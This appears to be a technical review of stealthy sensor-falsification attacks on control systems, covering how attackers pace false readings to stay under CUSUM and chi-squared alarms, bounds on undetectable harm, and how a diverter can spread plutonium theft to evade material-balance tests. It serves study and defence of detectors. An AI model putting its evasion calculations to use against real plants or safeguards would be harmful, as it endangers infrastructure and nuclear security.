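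The simulated operator also checks that the reported flows balance, since water that enters a junction has to leave it. False readings that broke this rule produced discrepancies of up to 400 gallons a minute, which a basic check would catch. In this network, the need to balance flows limited the attacker more than the statistical alarm did, because attacks that kept the flows balanced without trying to avoid the alarm did only slightly more harm than attacks that got past both.

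In the larger network, changing readings by at most 5% for five hours raised the day's pumping costs by 63%. The false readings pushed a pump into an inefficient range, and the effect continued after the attack ended. The simulation allowed pump speeds close to zero, which real utilities usually rule out, so the figure may be too high for a real network.

Mattos and colleagues found CUSUM less impressive in 10,201 simulations of the fluoride plant, where they compared it with PASAD, a detector that learns the normal pattern of a sensor's readings over time. CUSUM was more sensitive in some cases where the attacker's model was nearly right, but its results were erratic, and in the example they plot it raised the alarm much later than PASAD. They set both thresholds just above the highest value seen in attack-free runs and did not compare the detectors at a range of false-alarm rates. The simulated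 attacker did not adapt to either threshold, so the results don't show how much harm an attacker who did could cause.

Another option is to run two different detectors together. *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) pairs a conventional model-based alarm with a general forecasting model that uses only past data. The forecasting model could detect attacks that had been optimised to evade only the conventional alarm, but this defence relies on the attacker not knowing about the second detector.

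Many evaluations still use fixed attacks. *Sherlock* (2025), a dataset of power-grid intrusions, recommends reporting the number of attacks detected, the number of false alarms and the average time to detection. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports that a new detector caught one recorded attack on SWaT in 43.5 seconds, while an older detector took 88 seconds. An attacker who knew the new detector's threshold would not have used that attack. *zkSTAR* (2025) leaves out paced attacks, since its threat model excludes gradual damage over weeks or months.

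Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors*, take an approach closer to the 2016 metric. They calculate the least evidence an attacker must reveal to the detector per unit of harm. They tested a stateless detector on data from a hydraulic test rig with 17 sensor channels, where the harm is a false report that a worn part is healthy. The detector caught 82.8% of random corruptions of a single channel. But in 64.7% of the combinations of compromised channels and monitored parts they examined, an attacker could start to shift the health report while barely changing the detector's score.

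## A simulated plant and the limits that hold for any detector

The harm on the Singapore testbed depended on the alarm, the model, the controller and the researchers' choice of attack, and an experiment cannot easily separate their effects. In a simulated plant with known equations, researchers can calculate the worst undetected attack instead of searching for it. Some of the limits they find apply to only one kind of alarm, but one holds for any possible alarm.

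Carlos Murguia and Justin Ruths used a stirred chemical reactor with a heat exchanger in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*. Four numbers make up the reactor's state: the concentration of the product, its temperature, the temperature of the water in the cooling jacket and the temperature of the coolant. Sensors report the first three. The next state depends on the current state and the controller's commands, plus a random disturbance, and each reading is the true value plus sensor noise:

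next state = F · state + G · command + disturbance

readings = C · state + sensor noise.

F, G and C are matrices (tables of fixed numbers). F determines how much of the current state carries over to the next step. In the reactor, 83.5% of a deviation in concentration remains after one step, so the plant returns to normal by itself. C picks out the three quantities that have sensors.

The controller doesn't know the true state, so a Kalman filter estimates it. The filter predicts the readings from its latest estimate and compares them with the readings that arrive. The differences are the residuals, which it uses to correct the estimate:

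next estimate = F · estimate + G · command + L · residuals.

The gain L determines how strongly sensor readings affect the filter's estimate, and Kalman's formula gives the L that minimises the average squared error. In this simulation the disturbances have a variance of 1 and the sensor noise a variance of only 0.01, so the estimate moves about 99% of the way to each new reading. This makes the filter accurate in normal operation, but also means that false readings can easily distort its estimate.

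### Tuning two alarms to the same false-alarm rate

The alarm combines the three residuals into one chi-squared score by dividing each residual by its standard deviation in normal operation, squaring the result and adding up the squares. A matrix version of the formula handles sensors whose residuals are correlated. With m sensors, the score averages m in normal operation, so the average here is 3.

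A chi-squared alarm is a stateless alarm on this score. It is easy to tune because normal scores follow a known distribution, called chi-squared, and the designer can look up the limit they exceed with the chosen probability. For false alarms on 2% of steps, the limit is 9.83.

CUSUM has two settings, the allowance κ and the alarm threshold h. κ must be above 3, the average normal score, or S climbs even when nothing is wrong. Murguia and Ruths prove that any κ above 3 keeps the average of S² bounded. In their simulation, S climbed steadily with κ 5% below 3 but not with κ 5% above it. To set h, they divide the range from 0 to h into small cells and calculate the probability that S moves from each cell to each other cell in one step. They then solve a set of linear equations for the expected number of steps to an alarm, and adjust h until this number matches the target. For false alarms on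 2% of steps, h is 12.32 with κ = 3.15 and 4.10 with κ = 6. The simulated false alarm rates were 1.96% and 2.02%.

A 2% rate means a false alarm every 50 readings, which few operators would tolerate, but the method also works for lower rates.

### How far a silent attack can push the estimate

The same powerful attacker as before chooses residuals that never set off the alarm. The reachable set contains all the states, or all the estimation errors, that this attacker can cause. Murguia and Ruths bound the estimation error, which is the gap between the true state and the filter's estimate. This error can become a real deviation in the plant. If the controller holds the estimated concentration at its target, the true concentration is off target by the full error.

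Suppose the attacker works only through the concentration sensor. CUSUM with κ = 6 allows a score of 6 at every step, which is a residual of √6, or 2.45 standard deviations. The filter turns this into 2.04 units of new error per step. Meanwhile, 83.53% of the old error carries over, so the total levels off when the loss equals the addition:

2.04 / (1 − 0.8353) = 12.4.

In this direction the reachable set is the interval from −12.4 to +12.4, while the ordinary error has a standard deviation of about 1. The same calculation with the published matrices gives the limits for the other settings:

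| Alarm, false alarms on 2% of steps | Largest lasting error in concentration |
|---|---|
| Chi-squared, limit 9.83 | 15.9 |
| CUSUM, κ = 6, h = 4.10 | 12.4 |
| CUSUM, κ = 3.45, h = 10.03 | 9.4 |
| CUSUM, κ = 3.15, h = 12.32 | 9.0 |

The chi-squared alarm allows √(limit/κ) times as much error as CUSUM. Murguia and Ruths ran their attack simulation with κ = 6, where the ratio is only 1.28, so CUSUM's advantage in their example is near its smallest. Elsewhere they overstate this advantage. They write that the chi-squared bound is at least twice as large with two sensors and false-alarm rates between 1% and 10%, but their formula gives 1.5 to 2.1 times.

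The threshold h has no effect on the lasting error. With κ = 3.15, an attacker who starts with a full burst causes an error of about 3.3 in the first step, but that error shrinks by a sixth at every later step. So κ determines the long-run harm, as it did for the bell-curve scores, except that here the harm levels off instead of adding up.

An attacker who controls all three sensors has to divide the same allowance among them. Murguia and Ruths calculated the combination with the greatest long-run effect. In this reactor, that combination acts mainly through the product-temperature sensor and also corrupts the estimate of the coolant temperature, which no sensor measures.

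### Plants that run away

The error in the reactor levels off because part of any deviation dies out at each step. Deviations in the testbed's water tank did not die out, so small errors added up. In an unstable plant, a deviation grows by itself.

A standard example is an inverted pendulum, a rod that a moving cart must keep upright. *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems* (Das, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2025) uses a version for tests in which any tilt the controller doesn't correct grows by about 5.7% per step, so it doubles in about 12 steps and is roughly 260 times larger after 100.

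An attacker who controls all the sensors can exploit this without causing large residuals. The attacker feeds the filter readings from a simulated pendulum that is balancing well, with realistic noise. The residuals then have exactly the same distribution as when there is no attack, and the controller sends the commands that the simulated pendulum needs. The controller is no longer balancing the real pendulum, so ordinary disturbances grow until it falls over. No alarm that relies on these readings can prevent this, whatever values the designer chooses for κ and h. A single sensor on the rod that the attacker doesn't control could reveal the attack.

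### A limit for every detector

The attack on the pendulum is undetectable because the false readings have the same distribution as normal ones. Most attacks change the distribution a little. Murguia and Ruths credit Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta's *Security in Stochastic Control Systems* (2015) with an approach to such attacks that covers arbitrary detectors. It measures stealth by the KL divergence between the attacked and the normal readings, and relates that divergence to the harm an attacker can do by shifting the state estimate.

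An attack is ε-stealthy if the KL divergence of the attacked readings from the normal ones over n steps is at most nε, for every n. Pinsker's inequality implies that no test on n steps can catch such an attack with a probability more than √(nε/2) above the test's false-alarm probability. With ε = 0.01 and 20 steps, this margin is 0.32, so a test with a 1% false-alarm probability catches the attack at most 33% of the time.

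A bound on the harm is easiest to prove for a plant with one state variable, where the attacker changes the commands but the sensors stay honest. The plant follows

next state = a · state + command + disturbance, reading = c · state + sensor noise.

Let R be the variance of the sensor noise and P the normal mean squared error of the filter's prediction of the state. If the noise is bell-shaped and the attack is ε-stealthy, the mean squared prediction error, averaged over the attack, is at most

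ρP + (ρ − 1)R/c²,

where ρ is the solution of ρ = 1 + 2ε + log ρ that is at least 1.

The proof uses the residuals, which contain the same information as the readings. In normal operation they are independent and follow a bell curve. Among all distributions with a given mean square, the bell curve centred on zero diverges least from the one seen in normal operation. An attack that multiplies the mean square by ρ therefore causes a divergence of at least ½(ρ − 1 − log ρ) per step. Setting this equal to ε gives the equation for ρ, and varying the size of the residuals over time does not help the attacker. Because the sensors are not compromised, the mean squared residual is c² times the mean squared prediction error, plus R. Solving for the error gives the bound.

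The simulated plant has a = 0.8, c = 1, R = 1 and disturbances with a variance of 0.68, which makes the normal mean squared error P exactly 1. The last column below gives the shortest possible average detection delay, by Lorden's formula, for a detector that knows the form of the attack and raises a false alarm once in 10,000 steps.

| ε | ρ | Mean squared error at most | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|
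| 0.1 | 1.77 | 2.54 | 92 steps |
| 0.01 | 1.21 | 1.43 | 921 steps |
| 0.001 | 1.06 | 1.13 | 9,210 steps |

An attacker who also reads the sensors can reach the limit by adding a random amount to each command, calculated so that the residuals stay independent and normally distributed but become slightly larger. At ε = 0.01, the only sign of the attack is that the residual variance is 21% too high.

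Reducing ε a hundredfold makes the attack take a hundred times longer to detect but cuts the additional mean squared error only twelvefold, from 1.54 to 0.13. If harm is the additional squared error summed until the alarm, the attacker with the smallest ε in the table does about eight times as much harm as the one with the largest.

The number a does not appear in the bound, so the bound also holds for unstable plants. This is consistent with the pendulum example because the attacker there controls different signals. When an attacker falsifies only the commands, the sensors still measure the resulting error, which shows up in the residuals. An attacker who falsifies the sensor readings can hide that error. In the plant with a = 0.8, an attacker who replaces the readings with those of a simulated plant has an ε of zero and raises the mean squared error to 2.78, which is more than the command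 attacker can achieve at ε = 0.1.

An attacker may also accept some risk of detection if the harm is worth it. *Optimal Attack against Cyber-Physical Control Systems with Reactive Attack Mitigation* (Lakshminarayana, Yau, Teo and Tan, 2017) studies such an attacker in a simulation of voltage control in a power grid, where each alarm from a chi-squared detector triggers a correction. A large false reading will probably set off the alarm and lose its effect, while a small one does little damage. The best attack adjusts its size at each step based on how earlier alarms and corrections have changed the error. Because false alarms also trigger corrections, the defender has to weigh the harm from needless corrections against the harm from missed attacks when setting the threshold.

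### What the attacker has to know

Plants don't normally transmit S, so an attacker can't easily hold CUSUM at its threshold from the first step. Murguia and Ruths call this an inherent security advantage of CUSUM over stateless alarms. They argue that reconstructing S would require every observation since the alarm was switched on.

Knowing S gives an attacker less of an advantage than that suggests. A score of exactly κ leaves S unchanged, so an attacker who keeps its score at κ from the first step doesn't need to know S. It gives up only the opening burst. In the reactor the burst fades, so the lasting error is the same 12.4.

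An attacker who wants the burst can often work out S by eavesdropping on the readings. It runs its own copy of CUSUM on them, starting at h and capped there. The true S can't be higher than the copy, so when the copy reaches zero, S must be zero too. With the reactor's settings, this would usually take a few steps for κ = 6 and a few dozen for κ = 3.15.

Hamid Reza Ghaeini, Nils Ole Tippenhauer and Jianying Zhou based an attack on the first of these ideas in *Zero Residual Attacks on Industrial Control Systems and Stateful Countermeasures*. Their attacker keeps every residual at or below κ, so S stays at zero and the value of h doesn't matter. In their test on a water tank, the attacker made each residual 70% of what the true reading would have produced, which also preserved the natural pattern of the noise.

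The attacker still needs its second estimator to track what the detector predicts, because the detector bases its predictions on false readings once the attack starts. Ghaeini and his colleagues point out that any noise the attacker can't observe makes its copy of the prediction drift from the real one. The size of this effect depends on the filter. In the reactor, an error in the attacker's copy of the concentration estimate shrinks to less than 1% of its size in one step, because the filter weights new readings so heavily.

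As a defence, they trained a classifier on labelled records of normal operation and of their own attack. It uses the commands, readings, predictions and residuals, and their sums over two minutes. The best version caught 99.6% of the attack records and wrongly flagged 0.04% of the normal ones, which at one decision a second would be a false alarm about every 42 minutes. But they split the records at random into training and test sets, so the classifier had probably been trained on records from just before and after many of the test records. The attacker also did not adapt to the classifier. The result shows that this attack leaves traces in the data, but another attack might not leave the same ones.

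### A power grid that has to obey its own equations

A grid operator can also check whether the estimated voltages and power flows are physically possible. *Unmasking Stealthy Attacks on Nonlinear DAE Models of Power Grids* tests how much this check restricts an attacker in a simulation of a standard 39-node grid. The model combines equations for how the generators change over time with power-flow equations that must balance at every moment.

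With no attack, the typical estimation error was about 0.3. A silent attack that ignored the power-flow equations raised it to 1.56 under the chi-squared alarm and 1.3 under CUSUM, but the estimates violated the equations as soon as the attack began. When the attacker also had to satisfy the equations, the error was about 1.3 under the chi-squared alarm and only 0.4 under CUSUM.

The researchers attribute CUSUM's better results to its memory, but their settings make this uncertain. The grid has 58 measurements, so a normal chi-squared score should average 58, and κ should be above 58. The researchers set κ to 50.14 from past residuals. Normal scores must therefore have averaged less than that, or S would have climbed without an attack. But they calculated the chi-squared limit from the theoretical distribution, which averages 58, and this probably made that alarm too lenient. It is also unclear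 why the same physical equations would nearly eliminate one attack and barely affect the other.

Another test compared a single CUSUM for all the measurements with a separate CUSUM for each. When the attacker controlled one measurement, the errors were similar. When it controlled 50, the error was about 2 with the single CUSUM and 0.5 with separate ones. With a single CUSUM, the attacker can divide one total among the measurements as it likes, whereas separate CUSUMs limit each measurement. The researchers note that separate CUSUMs need more computation and are likely to give more false alarms.

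The physics check also needs a threshold, because noise and changing loads keep even normal estimates from satisfying the equations exactly. The average discrepancy was 0.22. With the tolerance set at that level, the attacker could do little, but the error rose sharply when the tolerance was 0.6. The simulated attacker had complete knowledge of the grid, the alarms and the estimator, and the model of the generators was fairly simple.

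### A detector with guarantees, and the attacks they leave out

Many guarantees for alarms hold only in the long run or for one assumed distribution of noise. Das and colleagues propose a detector, AD-CPS, with finite-sample guarantees, which limit its error probabilities after a fixed number of observations. These guarantees hold for noise whose extremes are no more common than a bell curve's, if the designer knows an upper bound on the noise's variance. A formula gives the alarm threshold directly.

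AD-CPS combines the current reading with the two before it. For a plant with one state variable that keeps 80% of a deviation from one step to the next under its controller, the test signal is

0.4 · (previous reading) − 0.5 · (current reading) + 0.1 · (reading before the previous one).

The detector declares the current reading corrupt if the size of this signal exceeds the threshold.

The guarantee against false alarms applies only if the two preceding readings are honest, because an earlier false reading can make an honest one look wrong. It therefore does not cover attacks that continue without a break. In the simulations, violating the condition did not necessarily cause more false alarms when the noise was mild.

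The guarantee against missed attacks covers only attacks whose combined effect on the test signal exceeds the threshold by a specified margin. It therefore excludes every paced attack, and Das and colleagues acknowledge that they do not study stealthy attackers who stay below the threshold yet do serious damage. They also multiply the formula's threshold by a factor tuned in simulation, and the guarantees don't automatically apply to the adjusted threshold.

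They report that in their pendulum simulations, AD-CPS did about as well as a CUSUM-based detector designed for the attack. That attack added random false signals and did not respond to the alarm. An attacker who paced its signals could easily evade AD-CPS. The three weights in the test signal add up to zero, so a constant false offset cancels out after two steps. If the attacker increases the offset by the same amount at each step, the test signal, apart from noise, stays at 0.6 times that amount while the offset grows without limit. The version in the pendulum tests has the same weakness. It subtracts the current residual from the average of the last 20, so a constant residual disappears from the test once it has lasted 20 steps.

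## An attacker who shrinks the change as false alarms become rarer

An operator who gets too many false alarms raises the threshold. With CUSUM, this adds little detection delay if the attacker keeps behaving the same way, because the delay then grows only with the logarithm of γ, the average time between false alarms. In their 2026 paper, Ramtin and colleagues instead let the attacker respond to the less sensitive alarm.

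The attacker knows γ, the average number of steps between false alarms, and chooses a distribution for the readings that stays the same until the alarm fires. The larger γ is, the closer this distribution is to that of normal readings. The attacker doesn't see S or cancel the noise. The detector is as strong as theory allows. It is a CUSUM whose score is the log-likelihood ratio, computed using the attacker's true distribution, with h set to achieve γ.

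Ramtin and colleagues call an attacker covert if the detection delay is of the same order as γ, meaning it stays above some fixed fraction of γ however large γ becomes. A covert attacker still sets off the alarm, but at a rate comparable to that of ordinary false alarms. In the classical case, an attack that always lifts the average score by one standard deviation is detected after about 15 steps when γ is 10,000 and about 24 when γ is a million. Against a covert attacker, the same increase in γ makes the delay about a hundred times longer.

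### The condition for staying covert

Write q for the normal distribution of readings and q_γ for the attacker's. The outcome depends on the product γ · D(q‖q_γ). If it grows without limit as γ grows, the delay becomes a vanishing fraction of γ, and the attacker is not covert. If the product settles at a positive value, the delay settles at a fixed fraction of γ. If it goes to zero, the delay approaches γ itself, and the alarm comes no sooner than it would without an attack. (This assumes that D(q‖q_γ) and D(q_γ‖q) become equal in the limit, as they do in both of the paper's examples.)

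Two formulas explain these cases:

γ ≈ (e^h − h − 1) / D(q‖q_γ)

delay ≈ (e^(−h) + h − 1) / D(q_γ‖q).

When h is large, e^h dominates the first formula and h dominates the second, so the delay grows like log γ. When h is small, both numerators are close to h²/2, so the delay is almost the same as γ. A very faint attack produces very small scores, and the detector can keep γ at its target only by using a very low threshold, so the second case applies.

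If readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker raises their mean from 0 to μ, both divergences are μ²/2. The product is then γμ²/2, and the attacker is covert if μ is at most of order 1/√γ. An attacker who instead leaves the mean alone and raises the variance from 1 to 1 + σ² is covert only if σ² is at most of order 1/√γ.

Waiting times between events often follow an exponential distribution, where the relative change in the rate takes the place of μ. If γ is 10,000, an attacker could lengthen the average wait from 100 seconds to 101, and the best possible detector would need more than 5,000 waits to detect the change.

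The next table shows the results of the two formulas for a shift in the mean of readings that follow a bell curve, with γ = 10,000. The last column is the shift multiplied by the delay.

| Shift μ | Detection delay | Total shift before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 605 | 61 |
| 0.033 | 2,330 | 77 |
| 0.01 | 5,640 | 56 |
| 0.001 | 9,370 | 9 |

Lorden's formula holds for a fixed change as γ grows. For a shift of 0.01, it would give a delay of 184,000 steps, which can't be right because it is 18 times the average time between false alarms.

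### Total damage and the square-root law

Ramtin and colleagues define total damage as the delay multiplied by an increasing function of the divergence D(q‖q_γ). If the function is a square root, a shift of μ does damage of μ/√2 per step, and the total is proportional to the last column of the table. They prove that, among attacks that shrink as γ grows, total damage grows fastest when μ is of order 1/√γ. The delay is then of order γ and the total damage of order √γ.

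From the formulas, the attacker's best shift is about 3.3/√γ, which the detector catches after about 0.23γ, for total damage of 0.77√γ. An earlier paper, *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2025), studies an idealised, continuous stream of readings, for which both formulas are exact. In that setting, a shift of exactly 1/√γ gives a delay of 0.563γ. The paper's plots also show the maximum damage at shifts of 1/√γ or somewhat more.

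The attacker's gain from pacing depends on taking damage per step to be the square root of D. If damage per step is instead D^ρ, with ρ between 0 and 1, the largest total damage is of order γ^(1−ρ). At ρ = 1, where damage is proportional to the square of the shift, pacing no longer helps the attacker. Total damage is then about log(γD), which grows with D, so the attacker does better with a strong attack, even though the alarm catches it quickly.

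The √γ total is a version of the square-root law in covert communication, the study of how to send messages without anyone noticing the transmission. Over n uses of a noisy channel, a hidden sender can transmit only about √n bits. This is because adding μ to each of n readings raises their sum by nμ, while noise alone moves the sum by about √n, so the change stays hidden only if nμ is not much larger than √n. In change detection, γ takes the place of n, because a detector that raises a false alarm every γ steps can't usefully add up evidence over a much longer period.

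Classical work on covert communication usually assumes the watcher knows exactly when a transmission might start. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2014), in *Covert Communication Gains from Adversary's Ignorance of Transmission Time*, studied what the sender gains when the watcher doesn't know this time. Huang, Wang and Poor (2021), in *On Covert Communication Against Sequential Change-Point Detection*, also gave the watcher a sequential alarm. They found that the total power a hidden sender can transmit follows the same √γ law, and that the sender can get more information through if the watcher uses a stateless alarm instead of CUSUM.

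A square root also appears when the defender is the one hiding. *Covert Bayesian Quickest Change Detection* (Lo and Bloch, 2026) considers a defender who has to probe a system to find out whether it has changed, while an eavesdropper watches for probes. Hidden probing shortens the detection delay by an amount that grows with the square root of |log α|, where α is the allowed probability of a false alarm, but it can't improve the delay's leading term.

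### Overshoot

Statisticians have used the two formulas for γ and the delay since the 1970s as approximations that ignore overshoot, the amount by which S lands above h when it crosses. Overshoot hardly matters when the threshold is high. But at μ = 1/√γ the detector's threshold is only about 0.86 on the log-likelihood scale, so an overshoot of 0.5 would make the formulas badly inaccurate. For fainter attacks, the threshold goes to zero.

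Ramtin and colleagues therefore had to prove that the overshoot vanishes. For a shift in the mean, the score of a reading x is μx − μ²/2, so the scores shrink along with μ. But a bell curve has no upper limit, so a rare large reading might still carry S far past h. The proof considers only scores that exceed a given level and bounds the average amount by which they exceed it. As μ goes to zero, this average is at most about 0.8μ, so it goes to zero too. The same argument for changes in variance takes up most of the paper's long appendix.

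The paper proves the formulas for a fixed threshold but applies them to one that changes with γ. This is safe for a covert shift in the mean, where the overshoot is of order μ and the threshold is about √γ times larger, but it would need checking for other distributions.

At realistic values of γ the overshoot is small but not zero, and Siegmund's approximation corrects for it. A running sum of readings with unit noise goes past the threshold h by about 0.583 on average, and falls below zero by about the same amount before the reset. The approximation adds both amounts to the threshold, giving h + 1.166.

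### The best pace against a fixed CUSUM

Most operators won't retune CUSUM to a particular attacker. So take the fixed alarm from before, with κ = 0.5, h = 5 and γ = 938, and an attacker who raises the average score by μ but can't cancel the noise. Anand and colleagues give Siegmund's approximation for a stream with no attack. For a shifted stream, κ − μ replaces κ:

steps to the alarm ≈ (e^(2G) − 1 − 2G) / (2(κ − μ)²), where G = (κ − μ)(h + 1.166).

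With μ = 0.05, κ − μ is 0.45 and 2G is 5.55, so e^(2G) is about 257 and the alarm takes (257 − 6.5)/0.405, or 619 steps. At μ = κ the formula becomes 0/0, and its limit is (h + 1.166)², or 38 steps.

The table below shows the total harm if harm per step equals the shift. The last two columns are for a CUSUM with the same γ and with κ set to half the shift, which assumes the shift is known.

| Shift μ | Steps, κ = 0.5 | Total harm | Steps, κ = μ/2 | Total harm |
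|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 619 | 31 | 414 | 21 |
| 0.13 | 330 | 43 | 180 | 23 |
| 0.25 | 142 | 35 | 82 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 19 | 31 | 15 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Against the fixed alarm, the attacker's best pace is about 0.13, roughly a quarter of κ. Going slower doesn't help, because even a harmless stream sets off the alarm after 938 steps on average, and that ends the attack. Slowing down from 0.13 to 0.05 cuts the harm per step by 62% but makes the run only 88% longer, so total harm falls. As the pace approaches zero, total harm does too, because the average run can't exceed 938 steps.

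An attacker who can cancel the noise can do up to 505 units of harm in 1,000 steps without raising an alarm. If the noise remains, the same CUSUM limits the attacker to about 43 units in total.

The figure of 43 depends on what the operator does after an alarm. If an investigation finds the attacker only half the time, and the attacker carries on after the alarm resets, the expected total doubles at every pace, so 0.13 is still the attacker's best pace. But investigators may find a faint attack harder to recognise than a strong one, in which case the attacker can do more harm in total by going slower. If the operator has grown used to dismissing alarms, the total has no limit.

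The table also leaves out very large shifts. One step of 50 does more harm than any of the attacks listed, even though the alarm fires immediately. Only a cap on the size of a single action can prevent that harm.

### Many devices, and attackers who don't know γ

The group's work on covert attackers began with denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker uses thousands of hijacked home devices to flood a target with traffic. In Ramtin, Nain and colleagues (2021), *Fundamental scaling laws of covert DDoS attacks*, the defender monitors traffic at the edge of the network and uses a likelihood ratio to compare how well a normal model and an attack model fit it. The amount of traffic an attacker can send covertly grows with the square root of the number of homes with hijacked devices. With a hundred times as many homes, the attacker can send only ten times as much hidden traffic, so each home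 has to send a tenth as much.

This is the same law with homes in place of time steps. The researchers tested it on data from thousands of home routers at a mid-sized internet provider, so it has some empirical support. *Are Covert DDoS Attacks Facing Multi-Feature Detectors Feasible?*, by Ramtin, Towsley and colleagues, shows that the square-root law still holds when a detector watches several features of the traffic at once, provided those features jointly follow a bell curve. In tests with traffic from real users, the predicted switch between hidden and detectable attacks still appeared.

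The 2025 and 2026 papers both assume an attacker who knows γ and attacks at a constant level. *Quickest Change Detection in the Presence of Covert Adversaries* (Ramtin, Hare and colleagues, 2024) introduced the measure of total damage and studied an attacker who doesn't know γ and changes its behaviour over time. Such an attacker could, for example, make the shift at step t equal to 1/√t. The shifts then add up to about 2√n after n steps, while the evidence against the attacker grows only like ½ log n.

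Hiding may also use up the attacker's resources. *Quickest Change Detection in the Presence of Transient Adversarial Attacks* (2022) models an attacker who uses resources to alter the distribution that the sensors record, and a defender who uses a stateless alarm. An attacker whose resources run out can hide only for a limited time. None of these attackers has to meet a quota by a deadline, unlike someone who wants to remove a fixed amount of nuclear material within a year.

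### When the detector doesn't know the attacker's distribution

Knowing q_γ helps the defender, but a real detector rarely knows it. A CUSUM that knows q_γ is the optimal detector, so an attacker who is covert against it is also covert against every other alarm with the same γ. But the √γ limit on total harm applies to this ideal detector, and an ordinary one may allow much more.

At γ = 938, the worst case for the fixed CUSUM is 43 units of harm, compared with about 23 for a CUSUM that knows the shift. Raising h from 5 to 9.6 makes false alarms a hundred times rarer. By Siegmund's approximation, the most harmful attack is then a shift of about 0.06, which lasts 33,000 steps and does about 2,000 units of harm. The worst case for a detector that knows the shift rises only to about 235. So with κ fixed, the harm grows almost in proportion to γ. An operator who looks only at the delay for a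 shift of 1 would miss this, because that delay rises only from 10 steps to 20.

Lowering the allowance κ to 0 makes the maximum harm grow with the square root of γ again. During an attack, S then rises by at least μ per step on average, and when the alarm fires, S equals h plus a small overshoot. The average total harm before the alarm is therefore at most h plus the overshoot, whatever pace the attacker chooses. Because γ is about (h + 1.166)² when κ = 0, h is close to √γ. At the higher value of γ, this caps the total harm of any small or moderate shift at about 306, without any knowledge of the attacker's distribution. But a shift of 1 now takes about 300 steps to detect instead of 20. Running both alarms side by side, with somewhat higher thresholds, would cover both cases.

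*RoS-Guard* (2025) lists several more general approaches to uncertain distributions. One designs the alarm for whichever distribution in a known set is hardest to detect. Another allows for every distribution within a set distance of a reference distribution. Both are hard to apply against an attacker who can make the change arbitrarily small, because the hardest change to detect is then no change at all. The designer therefore has to decide in advance on the smallest change worth catching.

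If the defender knows what the attacker wants, it can sometimes work out which distribution the attacker will use. *Quickest Detection of Adversarial Attacks Against Correlated Equilibria* (2025) derives the family of distributions that gives an attacker the best trade-off between impact and detectability, and builds a detector using quickest change detection. The paper tests the detector on a routing game based on the Sioux Falls road network. The approach is limited by how accurately the defender guesses the attacker's aims.

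The detector also needs a very precise estimate of the normal distribution. At γ = 10,000, the most harmful shift against an ideal detector is 0.033 standard deviations, and an error of that size in the assumed normal average has the same effect on S as the attack. Estimating the average to within 1/√γ takes about γ clean readings, which is as many steps as the operator wants between false alarms. Lo and Bloch likewise assume that both sides know all the distributions, and leave to future work the case where they don't.

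## Nuclear material accounting and removal in small amounts

Someone who wants plutonium for a bomb needs a certain amount, perhaps by a certain date. Inspectors close the books after a fixed time and must then declare whether anything is missing. With the amount and the time limit fixed, the pacing problem is to find which way of spreading a theft of M kilograms over n periods is hardest to detect, and which test works best against it.

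The suspect here is the plant's operator or the state behind it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks states with civilian nuclear plants for diversion, the inspectors' term for turning nuclear material to weapons. In an abrupt diversion, the operator or state takes the whole amount in one period or a few, while in a protracted diversion it takes a little at a time over many periods.

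### The material balance

Inspectors rely on the fact that matter doesn't vanish. At the end of each period they calculate

material unaccounted for = opening inventory + inputs − outputs − closing inventory.

This balance would be zero with perfect measurements and no theft or loss, but in practice it never is. *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material* (Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg, 1985) uses a model of a large plant that extracts plutonium from spent reactor fuel. In five working days, about 251 kg of plutonium enters the plant and the same amount leaves, nearly all of it as product. Another 450 kg sits in tanks and pipes. The instruments are accurate to within 1% for everything except the small waste stream, but 1% of such quantities is still kilograms of plutonium. The standard error is 2.1 kg for each inventory, 2.6 kg for the measured input and 4.0 kg for the whole five-day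 balance.

If the errors follow a bell curve and the inspector accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, the alarm threshold for one such balance is 1.645 × 4.0, or 6.6 kg. A diverter who takes 6.6 kg in those five days has an even chance of being caught, and one who takes 13.2 kg has a 95% chance. (Avenhaus and colleagues give 1.8 kg for the even chance, which contradicts their formula.) The IAEA treats about 8 kg of plutonium as enough for a bomb.

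### The spread that is hardest to detect

Avenhaus and Jaech solved the problem for n periods in 1981. The diverter chooses non-negative amounts m₁ to mₙ that add up to M. The inspector may choose any test on the n balances that has a given false-alarm probability. The errors in the balances follow a joint normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ, which gives the variance of each error and how much each pair of errors varies together.

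Write **1** for a column of n ones. Multiplying Σ by **1** adds up each row of the table, so entry i of Σ**1** is the covariance between the error in balance i and the error in the total. Adding up all the entries gives V = **1**ᵀΣ**1**, the variance of the total. The solution has two parts:

- the diverter takes m* = M · Σ**1** / V
- the inspector adds up all n balances and raises the alarm if the total is too large.

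To see why this is an equilibrium, suppose first that the inspector tests the total. Its average is M however the diverter spreads the theft, and its variance is always V. The probability of detection is therefore

Φ(M/√V − z),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and z is 1.645 for a 5% false-alarm probability. The individual amounts don't appear in the formula, so the diverter gains nothing by choosing a different spread.

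Now suppose the diverter uses m*. For any known spread m, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, implies that the best test uses the log-likelihood ratio. With y for the list of observed balances, this is

mᵀΣ⁻¹y − ½ mᵀΣ⁻¹m.

When m is m*, the Σ in m* cancels the Σ⁻¹, and the first term becomes M/V times the unweighted sum of the balances. The best test is then the test on the total, so the inspector can't gain by switching either.

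The spread m* is the hardest to detect. The best test against a known spread m detects it with probability Φ(√(mᵀΣ⁻¹m) − z). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, mᵀΣ⁻¹m is at least M²/V, with equality only at m*.

The diverter thus takes most in the periods whose errors contribute most to the error in the total. If the errors are independent, the amount taken in each period is proportional to the variance of that period's error, so the diverter takes four times the usual amount in a month with twice the usual standard error.

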